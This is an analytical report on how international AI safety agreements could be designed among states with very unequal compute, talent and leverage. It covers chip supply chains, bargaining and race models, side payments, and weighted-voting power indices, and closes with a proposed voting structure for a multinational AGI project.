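# Designing AI agreements among states of very unequal capability and leverage

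## Who holds the compute, talent and chips, and what it means to bind a state

An international AI safety agreement is a promise between governments to limit or supervise how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Proposals include caps on the computing power used to train one model, tests before release, and inspections of data centres. Most of what such an agreement would regulate is in the United States and China. They hold most of the world's *compute* (the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models), and their companies build almost all *frontier models*, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

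An agreement therefore requires the largest concessions from the states that need it least. A country with no frontier laboratory gives up little by promising not to train dangerous models, and it gains some protection from other countries' models. The United States would give up freedom of action in a field where it leads, and no outside authority could force it to comply. Leading states would also benefit, since an AI system that escaped human control would endanger the country that built it as well as its neighbours. But a leading power can take many precautions on its own, while other states have to persuade it to take them.

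### Compute, money, talent and models

The imbalance is widest in compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Both figures are from October 2026 and are based on customs records. China's share is smaller when counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025.

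That lower figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the combined processing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute, and including it would raise the 5% to perhaps 7% or 8%. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because China discloses so little. Analysts' estimates of the overall ratio are similar. Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine times.

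Private companies own most of this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the US government accepted a limit, it would have to implement that limit by regulating a handful of very large firms.

Spending is just as uneven, though the available figures measure slightly different things. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. The website *US vs China* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The private investment figures exclude state funding, so they probably overstate the gap.

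Talent is distributed differently. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. In 2025, 41% of them worked in China and 34% in the United States. Three years earlier, the United States had led by 46% to 27%. American institutions still attract more researchers than they lose, but 69% of the researchers who took their first degree in China now also work there, up from 57%. These shares come from a sample at one conference, and a broader count can reverse the order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which covers AI researchers and developers generally, still ranks the United States first. But on the narrower measure, an agreement that bound only the United States would miss the country where the largest group of elite researchers works.

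The two countries also dominate the output of models. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea; no other country had more than one. Researchers at Epoch AI choose the "notable" models by hand, so the count does not include every model. The writer Dror Poleg added up the estimated training compute behind the frontier models in Epoch's database and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

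Yet the lead in capability is only months long. It is fairly easy to measure with *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each leading open model a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Wang puts the American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. All of these estimates depend on which tests go into the index. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

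The United States leads China by seven to one in compute and by three to nine months in models. These figures suggest that limits on American data centres would reach most of the world's capacity, but that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese laboratory could publish a comparable model within the year for anyone to download. That is less likely if Chinese laboratories keep up through *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, because an American pause would then slow them as well.

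### The chip supply chain

Making an AI chip takes work in several countries. American companies lead in design. Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, although its expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, followed by the American firm Micron, and Japan provides many of the specialised chemicals. China supplies about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry,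 2026), but it is weak in almost everything else. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

Several of these stages are *chokepoints*, meaning that few firms or states control them and others cannot quickly replace them. Some belong to *middle powers*, states other than the two leading AI powers that have real economic or technical weight. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that none of them can match either leader alone. A middle power can hold an indispensable part of the supply chain, which may give it some influence over the leaders, and still depend on them for the finished product.

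### What "binding" a state can mean

No government stands above states, and international law rests largely on consent. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto such decisions. An agreement can therefore bind either of them only in a weaker sense than a court binds a citizen. "Bind" can mean four different things here, which are useful to separate.

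*Joining* is formal acceptance. In the United States a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so a president's signature alone is not enough to join. *Depth* is how much an agreement changes what states would otherwise have done. *Compliance* is doing what the text requires. *Staying in* matters because many treaties let a party leave after giving notice.

Suppose a treaty caps the compute that may go into one training run. If negotiators set the cap at ten times the largest run anyone has planned, both leading powers could join and comply perfectly for decades without changing how they use their data centres. If they set it at half the largest planned run, the treaty would be deep, because it would require a change of plans, and each year afterwards the parties would have a reason to cheat or leave. A perfect compliance record therefore shows little about a treaty's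 effect unless we know what the parties would have done without it.

A state's *outside option* is what it can expect if it stays out of an agreement or leaves it. This depends partly on what the state would do without the agreement. The United States could carry on with most of the world's compute, while a small state may have to take whatever access others grant. It also depends on the other parties. Leaving a treaty is much more attractive if the remaining members continue to show restraint than if the treaty immediately collapses and a race restarts.

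Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the United States would lose less from restraint than its politicians fear. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each puts half a unit into research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI across its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's remaining half unit. It could therefore hold research below full speed and keep a large advantage in use. The argument relies on the compute lead lasting, which depends on export controls, and Parrack concedes that a lead in models means little if a rival can steal them. A leader with that much spare compute is also as able to refuse the limits in an agreement as to accept them.

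Since no higher authority can enforce a treaty between states, the parties have to enforce it themselves. In a *self-enforcing agreement*, each party prefers to comply, given how the others would respond to a breach. The others must be able to detect the breach and be willing to carry out the response they threaten, and the harm from that response must outweigh the gain from cheating. Inequality makes this harder, because a response that would ruin a small economy may barely affect a large one.

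Shifts in power over time add to the difficulty. A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain that both sides want now fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. The Huawei forecast offers a plausible example. If Chinese officials expect their share of chip production to shrink by 2028, they have reason to doubt that an even stronger United States would keep its promises then. American officials who expect China to overcome its chip shortage would have the same worry about China's promises.

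*Leverage* is the ability to change another state's choice by granting or withholding something it wants. The United States used a good deal of it in 2026. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), Washington ordered the company Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order. Leverage differs from capability because it depends on how badly the other side wants something and whether it can get it elsewhere, so a state with no frontier model can still have some leverage.

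### Three devices for unequal states

Negotiators have three main ways to write inequality into an agreement, and they can combine them.

*Weighted voting* gives members different numbers of votes, for example by contribution, use or capability, to reassure powerful states that many small ones will not outvote them. The *quota*, the share of votes needed to pass a decision, matters as much as the weights because it determines who holds a *blocking share*, large enough that no decision can pass without its holder. If votes in an AI body followed Epoch AI's compute shares, the United States alone could pass any decision by simple majority, and the other members would have little reason to take part. A *double majority* rule limits that power by requiring a decision to win two counts, such as a majority of states and a majority weighted by contribution. Any such rule risks leaving the body unable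 to decide anything against its dominant member.

*Differentiated obligations* are duties that differ between parties to the same agreement, and there are three ways to draw the difference:

- **By status.** The text sorts states into classes with separate duties, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for states with recognised nuclear arsenals and states without. This is clear, but a list of "AI powers" written in 2026 could soon be out of date.
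- **By timetable.** All parties accept the same final duty, but some have longer to meet it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries extra years in this way. Delay is costlier in AI. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so a party growing at that pace during a two-year grace period would end it with almost eleven times as much.
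- **By threshold.** One rule covers everyone but applies only above a certain size, such as a given amount of training compute. On paper all states are equal, while in practice the duty falls on the United States and China. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, though. Stanford HAI describes one model that matched another on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and a fixed threshold on size would miss gains of that kind.

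A *side payment* is money, technology, access or security given to a party to make joining or complying worthwhile. Rich states usually pay poorer ones. In an AI agreement, however, the state whose restraint matters most is the United States, which is also the richest. No plausible sum of cash would persuade a country whose companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it would have to be offered something else, such as secure supplies of rare earths or matching restraint by China.

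China wants chips from the United States, but supplying them adds to the capacity that an agreement would try to limit. In January 2026 the US government began to allow case-by-case sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so by rough arithmetic from Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, a million H200s would add about half to the compute China had at the end of 2025.

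For any of these devices, or a mixture of them, to work, a dominant state must be willing to join, change its conduct as a result rather than do what it already meant to do, and stay once its lead has grown or a rival has begun to catch up. A generous blocking share may persuade the state to join but ensure that the agreement doesn't change its conduct, while a strict cap may be enough to change its conduct but deter it from joining.

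## What bargaining models say about agreements between unequal states

Economists and political scientists use bargaining models to work out when self-interested states will make a deal and keep it. The modeler assigns each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a state values it, and then checks whether any state could do better by choosing differently. Because these payoffs are nearly always assumptions, the models can show what conditions an agreement would need to last, but not whether the United States and China meet them.

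### Joining, and paying others to join

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) presents the standard model of self-enforcing treaties, which predicts how many countries would sign a treaty to protect a shared resource. Signatories choose their effort jointly, while outsiders act in their own interest and still benefit from what the signatories do. A country signs only if it does better inside the treaty than outside, given how the others would react to its absence. Barrett concluded that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource, and that membership grows large mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating.

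A simplified version with ten identical countries shows why. A country that restrains itself loses 5 and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. No country acts alone, because it would lose 5 to gain 2. If three act together, each gains 6 and loses 5, so each is better off by 1. If one of them left, the other two would each lose 5 to gain 4 and would stop, so all three would end up with no gain. The group of three is therefore stable. A fourth country would be better off by 3 if it joined, but it already gets 6 by staying out. The treaty stops at three members, and the world gains 45 out of a possible 150. If the benefit is only 0.6, restraint isn't worthwhile until nine countries act together, so nine join, but full cooperation is then worth only 10 in total.

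Payments do little to help these identical countries. The three members could together offer the fourth a payment of 3 to cover its loss from joining, and each would still end up with 2 instead of 1. But any of the three could then leave, knowing that the remaining three would carry on, and collect 6 as an outsider instead of 2.

In *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), Barrett showed that payments between countries widen participation chiefly when the differences between those countries are large. Dong reached a similar conclusion from a survey of the theoretical literature in *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries*. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) found that without payments, inequality has no important effect on membership. With payments, membership rises when countries suffer unequal damage from the problem, but not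 when they differ only in the cost of solving it. A country that suffers heavily has a lasting reason to pay, and it can't easily swap places with the country it is paying.

AI has fewer essential parties than most environmental problems, so unequal stakes may be a bigger obstacle than sheer numbers. Take an invented agreement among eleven states, with these payoffs:

| | Gain from the agreement | Loss from the agreement | Net |
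|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Rival | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| Nine other states together | 50 | 5 | +45 |
| Total | 130 | 95 | +35 |

The agreement leaves the leader worse off by 20 and the others better off by 55, a net gain of 35 for the group. The leader therefore refuses unless the others pay it at least 20, and they could pay up to 55. Any payment in that range leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be without an agreement, and the leader can hold out for close to 55 because the others lose so much if it refuses.

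The payers also have to agree among themselves. If the nine smaller states split a payment of 20 equally, each gives up about 2.2 of an average gain of 5. If any one refuses, the other eight can make the full payment at 2.5 each and still profit, so each state has a reason to let the others pay. The treaty could make every contribution a condition of its taking effect, but this would work only if the states were willing to abandon a profitable agreement over one missing payment. The rival has a further reason not to contribute, because its payment would strengthen the state it most fears.

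The result depends on how well the leader would do without an agreement. If the leader lost 100 instead of 60 by accepting restraint, it would need 60 in compensation, but the others would pay at most 55. If the leader came to believe that uncontrolled AI was more dangerous to itself, and its gain from the agreement rose from 40 to 60, it would join without payment. Evidence about the danger can therefore replace a side payment. Side payments have worked in practice, as in the treaties on fur seals and the ozone layer, but neither treaty required a state to give up a technological lead.

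### Why punishment deters the strong less

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. The usual model of compliance is a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does best by cheating while the other complies, but both do better if both comply than if both cheat.

Let T be what a state gets in the round when it cheats, R what it gets in each round of mutual compliance, and P what it gets in each round after the agreement breaks down. Patience, written δ, is the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1. A state that always complies receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats receives T once and P ever after, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

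R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose each state gets 10 in a round when it cheats and 6 when both comply. After a breakdown, the leader still gets 5 per round, but the follower gets only 1. The leader will keep complying only if it values the next round at least 0.8 times as much as the current one, while the follower's threshold is about 0.44. Both would gain 4 by cheating, but in every later round the leader would lose 1 and the follower 5. Stronger states are therefore harder to deter, even when they gain no more from cheating, because they do better without the agreement.

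Slow detection raises both thresholds. If a state can cheat for two rounds before anyone notices, the patience each state needs is the square root of its earlier figure, about 0.89 for the leader and 0.67 for the follower. A government that expects to lose office in a few years may find it hard to meet the leader's threshold.

Negotiators could change any of the three payoffs. Sanctions that cut the leader's breakdown payoff from 5 to 2 would lower its threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. Benefits that depend on continued compliance, worth 2 a round, would on their own lower it to 0.4. Hardware that cut the payoff for cheating from 10 to 7 would on its own lower it to 0.5. In this example, a reward of 2 for staying in lowers the threshold more than a punishment of 3 for leaving. Weaker states may also find it easier to offer rewards than to threaten a superpower.

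The calculation assumes that the victims of a breach would end cooperation for good. But the follower loses 5 in every round that it carries out this threat, so it would gain by forgiving the leader. Barrett's repeated model therefore allows only threats that the parties would not want to renegotiate after a breach. A leader that expects quick forgiveness has less reason to comply than the formula suggests.

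The same fraction appears in a recent model of an AI pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a single round in which a country can secretly resume development. If the other side catches it in time, both return to racing. To deter a breach, the chance of timely detection has to be at least (T − R)/(T − P). In Gan's example, the payoffs are 3.2 for an unanswered breach (T), 2.5 for mutual restraint (R) and 1.0 for a race (P), so a 32% chance is enough. The leader in the example above would need an 80% chance. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs, so this model doesn't capture the leader's greater ability to live with a breakdown. Deterrence is also a modest standard, since a country that cheated despite a 32% chance of detection would still succeed 68% of the time.

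### When a pause shifts power

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition for when a coming shift in power creates a commitment problem. Two states divide a stream of benefits, and either can use force to lock in a share, although force destroys part of the total. One state is weak now and will be stronger in the next period. To keep its rival from using force today, the weak state must offer at least as much as the rival could secure by force. It can hand over everything available now and promise some of what comes later, but it can't credibly promise to keep less for itself later than it could then take by force.

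The bargain fails if the most the rising state can credibly offer is less than its rival can lock in. Powell shows that this happens when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, which is the total minus what the states could each secure alone. In Powell's war example, patient states fight if conflict destroys a fifth of what is at stake and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by more than 25 percentage points.

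Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and other struggles in which someone can use power now to secure a later share. The mechanism applies to an AI race if a leader can use its present advantage to secure a lasting one. Suppose the future benefits of AI are worth 100. If the leader races today, it could secure 60 and the follower 20, while accidents and duplicated spending would destroy the other 20. An agreement to pause would save that 20, which is the surplus from the agreement.

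Suppose the pause lets the follower catch up until it could secure 50 by resuming the race, a shift in power of 30. The follower can then credibly leave the leader no more than 50, less than the 60 the leader could get by racing now. The leader therefore refuses to pause, although both states would be better off if the follower could bind itself to leave the leader, say, 65. If the follower's share would rise only to 30, the shift is 10 and a bargain is possible. A more destructive race also leaves more room for agreement, because avoiding it yields a larger surplus.

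The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which states bargain over territory that is a source of military strength. War doesn't follow as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, but it can follow when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, causes a large one. A pause made up of short stages, each with time for the leader to respond, should therefore be easier to accept than a long commitment that can't be revised.

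Gan's model gives some idea of how quickly AI power might shift. In it, a follower starts six months behind the leading country and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of techniques from the leader. Diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes. If the leader halts alone, the follower therefore takes 12 months to draw level, twice the original lead. Stronger protection against copying would lengthen that time.

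A mutual pause freezes the capability gap, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing, so a follower that cheats later can close the gap faster. The time it needs falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner as the pause goes on, which raises the cost of monitoring until it exceeds what the countries gain from the agreement. In the baseline, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

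The result depends heavily on how much computing power the follower is assumed to have. If it has as much as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterrence requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A large American lead in compute would therefore make a pause safer for the United States. The result also depends on what counts as winning. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. If winning instead meant being the first country to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, the leader in the baseline case would still win after restarting, and the follower would gain much less from a breach.

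Payments from leader to laggard face the same commitment problem. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models a leader that tries to persuade a laggard to stop racing. The laggard can take a single large payment and keep racing. If the leader makes regular payments instead, it will stop them once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten to race. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

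Sharing technology can secure an agreement when cash payments cannot. In the model, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard stops its own research. The gap stays constant, so the laggard can still return to the race if the leader stops sharing. The leader is sure to reach the final breakthrough first, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused.

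This bargain may require a gap of a particular size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only when the laggard is two steps behind. A laggard one step behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader three or more steps ahead sees no need to share. This result requires the final breakthrough to have high stakes and each smaller advance to bring moderately large benefits. If the smaller advances are worth little, a laggard far behind gives up even without a deal. If the laggard's accidents would harm the leader enough, even a leader far ahead may share. The laggard also has to accept that it will never reach the breakthrough first, which the United States and China have both treated as a central aim.

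### Why a dominant power might limit itself

The models discussed so far explain what would make a strong state refuse an agreement. Three older accounts of dominant powers offer explanations of what such states accept, and they lead to different expectations for AI.

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a dominant state may limit itself, giving up some immediate gains, to make the international order it builds last. Its power is greatest just after a major war, and it knows this advantage will fade. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. It reassures them by working through institutions that restrict its freedom, and so gains their consent to rules that may survive its decline and leave it in a better position later.

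Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that weaker states may join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than before. Powerful states can set it up without them, which removes the option of keeping the old system. Gruber calls this ability *go-it-alone power*. For example, a country might get 5 under the old system, 3 as a member of the new arrangement and 1 as an outsider. It would join voluntarily because 3 is more than 1, even though it would lose 2 compared with the old system. Wide membership is therefore poor evidence that an agreement benefits all its members or that its founders have accepted any real limit.

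In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser analysed who pays for NATO's military protection by treating it as a public good, which members enjoy whether or not they contribute. Suppose a shared defence project costs 10 and creates benefits of 30. A member that receives 60% of those benefits gains 18 and will pay for the whole project if it must. A member that receives 4% gains 1.2 and will wait for someone else to pay. The largest member therefore pays a disproportionate share of the cost, and the alliance still gets less defence than would be best for it as a whole.

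The accounts conflict because they make different assumptions about what the leader provides. Published safety research resembles Olson and Zeckhauser's public good because every country can use it, so the United States might fund most of it without a treaty. Access to chips and frontier models is easy to withhold, so a group that controlled it could leave outsiders worse off, as in Gruber's account, and use that power to make them accept its rules. Of these three accounts, only Ikenberry's gives the leader a reason to cap its own training runs, and only if the leader expects its advantage to shrink.

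That expectation is uncertain in AI. American officials may want to settle the rules early because the gap between the best American and Chinese models is narrow, or they may see no hurry because of forecasts of Chinese chip production. Ikenberry's account also requires institutions that the leader can't easily leave. If the leader would still get 5 out of a possible 6 after leaving, as in the earlier example, weaker states can take little reassurance from its membership.

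### How the size of a lead changes risk-taking

In models of AI races, close races are the most dangerous under some assumptions but not others. People often expect them to be the most dangerous because any delay could make a competitor lose its place. A model with two identical competitors, such as the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), can show why both rush but not what happens when one is ahead.

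*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which may be ahead, that each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of losing control of the resulting system. The winner gains 1, and in the harshest version the loser gets nothing. The main unknown is how much harm losing control would do, relative to the winner's gain. The table shows how large that harm must be before each state prefers to pause. It applies the paper's formulas to two evenly matched states and to a leader that would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike.

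| Choice | Evenly matched | Leader well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | Any cost |
| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

A large lead makes the leader more cautious and the laggard more reckless. When the cost lies between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, both pause, and the leader would do so whatever it expected of the laggard. Between two equal states, a mutual pause can hold at a lower cost, 1.6, but until the cost reaches 8.9 they could also get stuck in a mutual race because neither trusts the other to stop. Inequality thus raises the cost at which the laggard will pause, but makes a mutual pause less dependent on trust.

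These figures depend on the assumptions that leaders choose once between two options and that pausing carries no risk. In the model, a leader that pauses can also still win later, so it gives up little by waiting. A leader that expected to lose its advantage permanently during a pause would behave more like the one in Powell's model.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models when a state will use a technology before it has learned how to use it safely. In the model, two states gain knowledge at random intervals. Each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of victory but raises the risk of a disaster that harms both states.

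In this model, whether catching up makes the laggard more dangerous depends on its prospects and on *enmity*, meaning how badly the loser suffers from the other side's victory. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits. Catching up then increases risk, because the laggard now has something worth deploying. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning, it deploys technology it barely understands. Catching up then makes it safer, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to the fear of falling behind.

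Stafford and colleagues get this result by assuming that a state that is behind can still win, and that a state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk. When the game has several stable outcomes, they focus on the safest, so real states could do worse. They also find that a partial improvement in safety can increase the overall danger, which complicates plans to share safety research. States that had been holding back a powerful system may decide that it is now safe enough to use.

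Another source of disagreement is whose systems create the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, though they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. In the model, the risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond a steadily rising safety threshold. In one stable pattern, the follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the threshold and then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. When the hazard is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels either pattern can last, and at high levels only the one in which the leader stops can.

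In this model, a follower can race without causing harm as long as it remains behind. Gan instead assumes that each country's AI can cause a catastrophe by itself, and the results depend on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes. If it does, a two-year mutual pause cuts the assumed probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the second country continues developing and remains dangerous, the probability after the same pause is 79%. A leader that restrains itself, or even wins safely, may gain little protection unless the agreement also covers how the follower develops its systems.

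The companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that restraint by one of several equal competitors reduces risk much less than a common rule does. In its model, three identical laboratories complete the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under a common rule. If only one adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way.

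States may also misjudge the gap between them. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that when capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close may cut safety sharply to win. Inspections could therefore reduce competition when one state is clearly ahead and intensify it when the race is close, at least if they reveal capabilities before the parties have agreed on limits. According to Fudenberg and Koh, however, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain once it is in place, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

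These results make it hard to say whether export controls reduce danger by widening the American lead. A wider lead might reduce danger if China concluded that it could no longer win, or increase it if China still saw a chance and took greater risks to keep it. Reducing what the loser stands to lose has a more predictable effect. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, letting the loser keep 30% of the value of a safe victory halves the severity of catastrophe needed for two equal states to sustain a pause, from about 1.6 to 0.8. An agreement that guaranteed the follower a share of AI's benefits could therefore make restraint easier to sustain, even if it left the leader's advantage in place.

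## Weighted voting worked out in numbers

A state's real power in an international body depends on how often its vote can change the outcome, so a member can hold votes and still have no influence on any decision. Luxembourg was in this position in the Council of the European Union from 1958 to 1972, as Petróczy notes in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025). Its vote could not change the result, however the other members voted.

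### From votes to power

The usual measure is the *Banzhaf index*. To calculate it, list every possible *coalition*, meaning every group of members that might vote yes together. A coalition wins if its votes reach the quota. A member is *critical* to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. If ηᵢ is the number of coalitions to which member i is critical, and there are n members, then the index for member i is

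βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ).

Suppose there are three members, A with 52 votes and B and C with 24 each. They can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one in which nobody votes yes.

| Quota | Winning coalitions | Power of A | Power of B | Power of C | Share of coalitions that win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A, AB, AC, ABC | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 of 8 |
| 67 | AB, AC, ABC | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3 of 8 |
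| 80 | ABC | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 of 8 |

At a quota of 51, A wins alone, and B and C can't win even together, so their 48 votes never affect the outcome. At 67, A needs either B or C. A is critical to all three winning coalitions, while B is critical only to AB and C only to AC, so A holds three of the five critical positions. At 80, all three must vote together to win.

The quota can matter more than the weights. At a quota of 67, A could have anything from 34 to 66 votes, with B and C sharing the rest equally, and the power would still split 60, 20 and 20. Negotiating over whether A should get 45 votes or 55 would therefore not change any member's power. But if A had 52 votes, raising the quota from 52 to 53 would end its sole control. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (2014) notes that some reformers prefer to change the quota because members find that more acceptable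 than new weights.

Weights do matter when a small change moves a member above or below the quota. If A had 49 votes instead of 52 and the quota stayed at 51, B and C together could outvote it. Any two members could then pass a decision, and each would have a third of the power.

A higher quota also makes decisions rarer, as the last column of the table shows, and it may not even help the small members. B's vote is decisive in one of the four ways A and C can vote, whether the quota is 67 or 80. B's share of power rises from 20% to 33% only because A's vote is decisive less often at the higher quota.

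The main alternative is the *Shapley–Shubik index*, which is based on every order in which the members could join a coalition one at a time. A member's power is the share of those orders in which its votes bring the total up to the quota. With a quota of 67, A does this in four of the six orders, so it has 67% of the power instead of 60%.

With many small members, the two indices can disagree much more. Petróczy considers a body with a quota of 50% in which one member has 20% of the votes and 100 others share the rest equally. The large member has 74% of the power by the Banzhaf index and 25% by the Shapley–Shubik index. Under the Banzhaf index, each small state in effect votes by coin toss, so their votes nearly cancel out and the large member usually decides the result. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, lopsided splits among the small states are as likely as even ones. Petróczy prefers the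 Banzhaf index for such bodies because earlier research found that the Shapley–Shubik index underestimates the largest member's influence. However, if the 100 small states voted as a bloc, their 80% of the votes would leave the large member with no power.

### What a double majority changes

Suppose a decision now needs both 51 votes and the support of two of the three members. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) similarly treats the EU's tests of population and number of states as separate weighted votes and combines them into one rule.

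A can no longer act alone, but B and C, with 48 votes between them, still can't outvote it. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC, so power splits 60, 20 and 20, as it did with a single quota of 67. If the quota is already 67, the second test changes nothing, because any coalition with 67 votes contains at least two members.

A double majority therefore stops a member with most of the votes from imposing decisions, but doesn't take away its veto. The rule has more effect in a larger body, where a dominant member might otherwise reach the quota with one or two close allies.

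### A project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, contains unusually specific voting rules. It proposes that a group of mostly democratic states jointly build AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

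Votes would be based on equity in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders a combined 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have agreed not to train frontier models on their own. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would get votes.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would decide them alone, like A at a quota of 51. MacAskill accepts this because it makes the plan more attractive to Washington and speeds up decisions. Major decisions include the AI's fundamental goals, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. Each of these needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision but would need at least five other founders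 to pass one.

Four founders could also block a major decision together. MacAskill includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders because of their place in the chip supply chain, and those four would be just enough to block one that the United States wanted.

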